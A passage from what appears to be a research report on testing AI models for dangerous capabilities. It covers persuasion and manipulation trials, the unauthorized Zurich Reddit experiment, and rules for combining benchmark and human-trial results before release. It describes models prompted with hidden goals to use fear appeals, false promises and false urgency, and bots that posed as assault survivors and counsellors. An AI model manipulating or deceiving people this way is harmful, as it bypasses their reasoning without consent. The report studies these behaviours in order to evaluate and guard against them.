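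Tests with simulated targets can also overstate persuasiveness. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that ordinary models told to play a target can respond too strongly to crude persuasion. A model that merely repeats its demands might then score as well as one with good arguments. The simulated targets can also be much easier to move towards one side of an issue than the other.

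*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) took its human results from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark replies that changed their mind. The researchers showed models the same arguments and compared their reactions with those the original readers reported. They also varied whether a model answered as the reader or as an observer. Psychologists have long found that people expect messages to influence others more than themselves, so a tester who words this part of the prompt differently for two models could mistake the effect of the wording for a difference in persuasiveness.

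### Counting attempts

Researchers can count manipulative cues without judging whether anyone would change their mind. Akbulut and colleagues tested how well these counts predict human results in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to favour one of two funds. The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative cues in one version, and in the other they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

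Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to use them and 8.8% when it was not. Both versions changed more opinions than one-sided reading material did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On investments and health, the version told to manipulate clearly did better on only a few measures, such as reversing people's preference between two supplements.

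A developer who cut a model's cue rate from 30% to 9% could therefore report about 70% fewer replies with manipulative cues, even if the model changed people's minds about as often as before. Some cues may be counterproductive. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged other groups. These correlations are exploratory and do not show causation, since a model might appeal to fear because someone is already resisting.

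Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful even when it fails, because it tries to bypass a person's reasoning. On this view, the cue rate directly measures one kind of harm and is a surrogate only for changes in belief or behaviour. It should still come from real conversations where possible, because simulated participants drew more cues from the model than real ones did.

The number of factual claims predicts changes in opinion much better. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials of debaters and AI, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 experimental conditions. Accurate claims alone accounted for 75%. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, which erased its lead over the coached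 debaters.

The limits also made the AI's messages shorter and slower, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the claims. The 89% comes from only 13 conditions and may be too high for a new kind of model. Still, a language model can count claims at little cost, and in the 2025 study, GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. If developers cared only about opinions immediately after a chat, counting claims would be the most promising surrogate.

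### Whether attitudes predict actions

Most persuasion trials measure what people say they believe, which is a surrogate when the concern is what they will do. Hackenburg and colleagues measured political action directly in two experiments. A model tried to persuade each participant to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website.

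Conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the conditions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing. The two effects had a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

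A developer who counted factual claims would have predicted opinions well but picked the worst strategy for getting people to act. In the first experiment, telling models to use facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen prompts, but it raised signing by about 12 points, compared with about 13 for the random prompts. In the second, facts about the issue were the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies was the most effective, at 23.7.

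One reason may be that the conversations changed the opinions of some people and the actions of others. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. A test of attitudes can therefore miss an AI system's ability to get supporters to act, because their opinions hardly need to change.

The correlations are uncertain because each comes from few conditions. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. Chance errors also pull the estimates towards zero, especially because the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 points in signing. Attitudes and actions may therefore still be related, but both intervals exclude a correlation as strong as 0.92, which is what the breast cancer surrogate with an R² of 0.85 would correspond to.

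Measuring attitudes may still be good enough for coarse comparisons. AI beat professional canvassers at both changing opinions and raising money. In Hackenburg and colleagues' final experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had changed the AI's instructions to suit fundraising, so this does not show that a system tuned to change opinions would also have raised more than the canvassers.

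Even these actions are small, since signing a petition takes a minute and people donated from money they had just received. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. No trial here measured votes, large payments or medical decisions, so petitions and small donations remain surrogates for the actions that would do the most harm.

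### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

Developers disagree about whether persuasion is a risk that can delay a release. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, issued in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked categories, each graded from low to critical. OpenAI (2025) still listed it in a February update on its safety commitments. Two months later, OpenAI dropped persuasion and kept three tracked categories, judging that persuasion fell short of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety experts were divided over the framework's changes as a whole.

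OpenAI made this decision before the largest human trials had reported results, and those results support both sides. A single conversation has a modest effect that mostly disappears within a year, which fits OpenAI's view. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and nobody has measured how repeated conversations with the same system affect someone's opinions. Google DeepMind, whose staff led Akbulut and colleagues' study, included results on manipulation when it released Gemini 3 Pro.

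### Consent and the Zurich experiment

The most realistic persuasion trial would study people who do not know they are in one. Researchers from the University of Zurich ran such a trial on r/ChangeMyView. Their bots posted more than a thousand comments, some while posing as people such as a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and made it public in April 2025.

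The forum's users had not consented, although according to iAfrica, the researchers' instructions to the models claimed that they had. The university's ethics committee had told the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but the committee's decisions were "not legally binding", according to a university spokesperson quoted by 404 Media. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers did not follow the recommendations, that the lead researcher received a formal warning, and that the university would review such studies more strictly. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

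In a draft of their results, the researchers claimed that the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judged by how often users marked their view as changed. They decided not to publish, so other scientists could not properly check this figure. The experiment therefore exposed people to deception without producing reliable evidence.

Researchers could have learned part of the answer without sending anyone a new message by using the forum's archive, as *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* did. A trial with volunteers can also show how people respond to a new model, which an archive cannot. Such trials usually still involve some concealment. In the petition experiments, the models concealed that they were trying to persuade, because people who know this might respond differently. But participants had agreed to take part, and the researchers explained the purpose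 afterwards.

Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants more thoroughly, with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood. They also invented the funds, supplements and charities in their experiments, so nobody could go on to buy a harmful product or give money to a dubious cause. This makes the experiments somewhat less realistic, since people may be easier to sway about a product they have never heard of.

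Participants' consent does not cover everyone a trial affects. Based on group sizes and average effects, the petition experiments produced roughly 2,400 signatures that people would not otherwise have given. These went to real campaigns by established charities and pressure groups, which few people would consider dangerous. The same design with a petition against vaccination would be much harder to defend, even if every participant had consented to the trial.

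Researchers also have to protect the data. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example conversations from their trials against debaters and canvassers, partly because transcripts labelled with changes in opinion could help someone train a more persuasive model.

### Where surrogates are useful

Surrogates are most useful for choosing what to test on people. A team with 200 possible prompts could use a grader trained on human data to pick ten, then compare those in a human trial. It should also test a few of the other 190, chosen at random, to check whether the grader missed persuasive ones. If the team cares about behaviour, it should train the grader on actions such as signing or donating, since a grader trained on opinions may pick the wrong prompts.

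Automated tests can also find harmful content before volunteers see it. In the 2025 study, a language model's ratings of factual accuracy correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Such checks matter because participants are poor at noticing false claims. In the trials against debaters and canvassers, the share of a partner's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with how strongly participants felt that the partner had lied.

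Developers can also reasonably use simulated conversations to compare versions of a model, provided they treat a difference as a reason to look more closely. If an update doubles the number of claims or manipulative cues in the same simulated conversations, the model's behavior has changed. A simulated target's change of opinion is harder to interpret because the target's errors may differ between versions, and Hullman and colleagues warn that such differences can bias a comparison. For example, if the target gives way to long messages more easily than people do, a wordier update will look more persuasive than it is.

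A result that shows no difference deserves less trust than one that shows a difference. The model might have become better at getting supporters to act, which would not show up in its claims or in simulated opinions. Since a trial with volunteers can take less than two weeks, a developer has little reason to cancel one because a simulation found no difference.

Some kinds of persuasion, such as encouraging self-harm or recruiting people to violence, are too dangerous to test on anyone. For these, developers must rely on simulated targets, cue counts and trials on harmless topics. Even the trial results may not carry over to the dangerous topics, because Akbulut and colleagues found that persuasion in one of their three subject areas did not reliably predict persuasion in the others.

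## Deciding when to move to the next stage

Developers who use more than one test have to decide which to run first and how to combine the results. The order affects how many trials they run, and the rule for combining results affects how many dangerous models they miss.

### A worked example with 100 models

Suppose a developer tests 100 models, of which 10 give people dangerous uplift. A benchmark flags 90% of the dangerous models and 50% of the safe ones. A human trial flags 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. The benchmark therefore flags 9 dangerous models and 45 safe ones. If the developer runs human trials only on the flagged models, it runs 54 trials instead of 100.

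The developer could apply safeguards only if both tests flag a model. This rule would miss 28% of dangerous models (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). Alternatively, the developer could always run both tests and apply safeguards if either flags the model. This rule would miss only 2% of dangerous models (0.1 × 0.2), but it would flag about 52% of safe models (1 − 0.5 × 0.95).

| When safeguards apply | Trials | Dangerous models missed (of 10) | Safe models flagged (of 90) |
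|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests flag the model | 54 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| The trial flags it (no benchmark) | 100 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| The benchmark flags it (no trial) | 0 | 1.0 | 45 |
| Either test flags it | 100 | 0.2 | 47.3 |

If a developer adds safeguards whenever either the benchmark or the trial flags a model, it needs to run only 46 trials instead of 100, one for each model that the benchmark did not flag. The other models will get safeguards whatever a trial finds. This reverses the usual gate, in which a high score leads to a trial and a low score ends the testing.

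Requiring both tests to flag a model can never catch more dangerous models than using the better test alone. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, prefer acting on a positive result from either test for bowel cancer, because the priority is to avoid missing a case.

Requiring both flags also means that a weak trial can cause a developer to miss most dangerous models. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. With a trial that weak, a developer requiring both flags would miss 68% of dangerous models, compared with about 6% if it acted on either flag.

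### When both tests make the same mistakes

These figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent, which means that the trial is as likely to miss a dangerous model whether or not the benchmark missed it, and as likely to flag a safe model whether or not the benchmark flagged it. Poor elicitation could break this assumption by making both tests miss the same dangerous model. A trial that takes its tasks from benchmarks, as Zhang and colleagues' did, may also share the benchmarks' gaps.

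*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives formulas that allow for shared errors. For dangerous models, they become:

chance that both tests flag the model = 0.9 × 0.8 + c

chance that neither test flags it = 0.1 × 0.2 + c

Here c is the covariance between the two results, which is zero if the errors are independent. If c is 0.06 instead of zero, acting when either test flags a model misses 8% of dangerous models rather than 2%, while acting only when both tests flag it misses 22% rather than 28%. The trial catches two of every ten dangerous models that the benchmark misses, rather than eight. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern in medicine, where a second test is less sensitive among people whom a related first test has missed.

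*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives two limits that hold however strongly the errors are related. In this example, requiring both flags misses at most 30% of dangerous models, and acting on either flag affects at most 55% of safe ones. Requiring both flags also misses at least 20% of dangerous models, because the trial alone misses that many. Acting on either flag misses at most 10%, because the benchmark alone catches the rest, so in this example it always misses fewer dangerous models than requiring both.

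Fanshawe and colleagues show how misleading it can be to assume that tests make independent errors. One bowel cancer test caught nine of ten cancers, so if its errors were independent, two rounds should have caught 99%. When patients took the test again, it missed the same cancer, so the two rounds together still caught only nine. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, and repeating the same test probably produces more shared errors than combining two different ones.

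A developer that runs trials only on flagged models cannot measure these shared errors, because it never learns which unflagged models a trial would have caught. It should therefore run an occasional trial on an unflagged model, preferably one that scored just below the threshold.

### When the benchmark saturates

Now suppose models improve until the benchmark flags all 100 of them. The gate no longer saves any trials, because the developer has to run one for every model. It also no longer helps identify which models are dangerous. Before saturation, 17% of flagged models (9 of 54) and 2% of unflagged models (1 of 46) were dangerous. After saturation, every model is flagged, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is the overall rate of 10%.

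Requiring both flags is now the same as relying on the trial alone. It misses 20% of dangerous models, down from 28%, because the benchmark no longer wrongly clears any. However, the developer has to pay for 46 more trials. If it can still afford only 54, chooses which models to test at random and treats the rest as safe, it will miss about 57% of the dangerous ones. Acting on either flag would put safeguards on all 100 models, so the trials would no longer affect which models get them.

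A harder benchmark can make scores useful again for deciding whether to move to the next stage. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is different from the older LAB-Bench, tested whether AI agents could choose the next experiment in 20 cases from real laboratory records. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria, while Gemini 3.8 Flash met 18%, so the test can still separate models. But it covers drug discovery and genomics, and a low score would not safely rule out uplift. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge, so a user who asked the right question might get much better help than the score suggests.

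A developer could also run a computer-based human trial between the benchmark and the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues ran a trial of this kind, though ten participants spent two months on the written tasks. Recruiting more people and giving each of them fewer tasks would shorten the trial. However, novices with mid-2025 models already did several times better on some of these tasks than novices without them, so a trial like this would probably flag every leading model today.

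### The costs of mistakes and delay

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to put needless safeguards on a safe one. In the worked example, acting on either flag misses 1.8 fewer dangerous models than relying on the trial alone, but puts needless safeguards on about 43 more safe ones. Acting on either flag is therefore best if a miss is more than about 24 times as bad as a needless safeguard (42.75 ÷ 1.8). Relying on the trial alone is best if a miss is between about 3 and 24 times as bad, and requiring both flags is best below that. These figures leave out the cost of the trials.

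For biological risks, the ratio could be very high. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents associated a finding of fivefold uplift with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If the risk of an outbreak that kills more than 100,000 people is 0.3% a year, doubling it adds at least 300 expected deaths a year. This is a rough guide, since the respondents were not estimating the effect of releasing one particular model. Needless safeguards also do some harm, for example when a model refuses to answer legitimate scientific questions.

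This difference in consequences should affect how researchers design a trial. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold uplift (U = 5) as an example. If 5% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs about 76 people per group to meet that target at the usual significance level of 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter level of 0.005, which would raise the chance of missing a fivefold uplift from 5% to about 21% with the same number of people. That makes the stricter level a poor standard for deciding whether to remove safeguards, though it is sensible for announcing a scientific discovery.

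Waiting for a trial can also do harm, because people may be using the model in the meantime. In the worked example, the benchmark flags five safe models for every dangerous one. The developer should therefore apply safeguards immediately after a flag if a month of unprotected use of a dangerous model would do more than five times as much harm as a month of needless safeguards on a safe one. This assumes that the safeguards prevent all the harm from a dangerous model. If they prevent only half, the threshold rises to ten times.

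A trial can also take so long that newer models replace the ones it set out to test. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, but their paper appeared in February 2026. Participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, so the results do not describe a fixed set of models. Developers can use a trial this slow to guide later releases, as METR proposes, but not to decide whether to release a model planned for the next few weeks.

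A developer can mostly correct a mistake about a closed model when a trial's result arrives months later, but cannot correct one after publishing the model's weights. In the worked example, 2.2% of the models that the benchmark clears are dangerous, compared with 0.5% of those that the trial also clears. If the tests share errors as in the earlier calculation, the 0.5% rises to 1.8%, so the trial adds little protection. Before publishing weights, a developer should wait for a trial that could catch what the benchmark misses, such as one that measures physical work instead of written answers.

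### When to skip a stage or stop testing

A test is worth running before a decision only if a likely result would change that decision. A developer can therefore go straight to a human trial if the benchmark is saturated or the trial would take little longer than a surrogate test. It should also do so if no available surrogate has predicted the outcome it cares about.

A developer can stop at surrogate tests if a thoroughly elicited model clearly fails a test that is easier than the harmful task, provided the test meets the validity checklist given earlier. It can also stop if an updated model scores no higher than a version that already had acceptable results in a human trial, and shows no other change likely to affect users. If a result is close to the threshold, the developer should test further because the model has not clearly failed.

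When a benchmark result or a red-teamer's finding is a credible warning and a mistake could be very harmful, developers should apply safeguards without waiting for a trial. They can do this if they have built the safeguards in advance, as METR advises. They can then use the trial's results to decide whether to relax or strengthen the safeguards. Once a trial has found dangerous uplift, another trial on a more capable successor would rarely change the decision, so the developer should focus on testing whether the safeguards work.

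### Getting a useful answer sooner

Researchers can run a pilot without AI before the new model exists, so it does not delay the new model's test. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the comparison group to finish the core tasks, based partly on their pilot tests, but only 6.6% did. They could have caught the overestimate with a larger pilot. In a pilot of 30 people without AI, two or fewer would finish about 6% of the time if the true rate were 19%, but about 68% of the time if it were 6.6%.

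Continuous recruitment can remove much of the preparation time. Suppose ten people join the AI group and ten join the comparison group every week, and the task takes eight weeks. When a new model arrives, the AI group's next eight intakes can use it, and all 80 people will have finished after about 15 weeks. This is slower than starting everyone at once, but the laboratory, staff and ethics approval are already in place.

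Researchers who watch results as they arrive will be tempted to stop when the results suit them. Testing at five evenly spaced points, each time at the usual 5% significance level, raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. Repeated checks can produce false all-clears in the same way. Researchers should therefore decide in advance when to check the results, and require stronger evidence to stop early.

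A phased release can give researchers another comparison at little extra cost. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often release a product to some users before others anyway. If the company picks the first users at random, researchers can compare them with those still waiting. This works for outcomes that can be measured openly, such as changes in opinion, but not for misuse, which people try to hide.

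Setting the threshold before the results arrive avoids later arguments and makes a bad result harder to explain away. Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for success on one task after their trial ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the change to favour either group. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep a secure register of trial plans and have independent experts review the plans before data collection begins. A developer could record its thresholds there without publishing sensitive details.

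The threshold should come with an equivalence test, which asks whether the results rule out an uplift large enough to matter. If AI truly makes no difference, the number of people needed per group is roughly:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the success rate and d is the increase the developer wants to rule out. The value 1.645 limits the chance of a false all-clear to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of clearing a model that provides no uplift.

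| Success without AI | Increase to rule out | People per group (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | To 15% (U of 3) | 59 |
| 5% | To 10% (U of 2) | 235 |
| 20% | To 40% (U of 2) | 50 |

Choosing a task that about 20% of novices can finish without AI makes it much easier to rule out a doubling. But an easier task may be less like the harmful one, so researchers have to balance precision against realism.

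Suppose a trial has 50 people per group, and 10 succeed without AI. If 12 succeed with AI, the gain is 4 points and the upper limit is about 18 points. This is below the 20-point threshold, so the trial has ruled out a doubling. If 15 succeed with AI, the gain is 10 points and the upper limit is about 24, so the result is inconclusive and the safeguards should stay. Researchers could report "no significant difference" in both cases, but only the first justifies relaxing the safeguards.

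### A laboratory case and a persuasion case

The table shows a sensible sequence for each of two questions about a new leading model that runs only on its developer's servers. The first is whether the model at least doubles novices' success at laboratory work. The second is whether it changes political opinions by at least 2 points more on a 100-point scale than the developer's previous model does.

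| Step | Laboratory uplift | Political persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare safeguards, set the threshold and measure novices' success without AI | Set thresholds and check the model's messages for false claims |
| 2 | Test the model on decisions that novices got wrong in earlier trials | Run a trial with volunteers before release |
| 3 | Have experts look for dangerous strengths | Choose safeguards and release the model |
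| 4 | Release the model with safeguards | Survey the volunteers again after a month and later |
| 5 | Run a laboratory trial of the model without safeguards | Use the results to improve surrogates for later updates |
| 6 | Relax, keep or strengthen the safeguards | Revise the safeguards if the effects last |

For the laboratory question, the developer can skip benchmarks that every leading model passes. The decisions that Rodriguez and colleagues studied are more informative because they come from real failures. But 2026 models no longer make several of the old mistakes, so the new model will probably do well and the developer should expect to need a trial. A smaller model that clearly failed at step 2 might not need one. If the developer planned to publish the weights, it would have to finish the trial first.

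The developer puts safeguards in place before the laboratory trial because the trial takes months and failing to detect a dangerous capability could be catastrophic. The trial should test the model without the safeguards, because it is meant to find out whether they are necessary. If the result is inconclusive, the developer keeps the safeguards in place while recruiting more participants or designing a better task.

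For persuasion, the developer can run a human trial almost immediately. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for starting views, ruling out a 2-point increase takes about 1,240 people per group. At the pace of Hackenburg and colleagues' first petition experiment, recruiting both groups would take about two days, so a simulation would save very little time.

The trial should also measure an action, such as signing a harmless petition, because changes in opinion did not reliably predict signing in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. If about 40% of people sign after talking to the old model, the same 1,240 people per group would be enough to rule out a 5-point increase. The developer should investigate further if the trial fails to rule out either increase.
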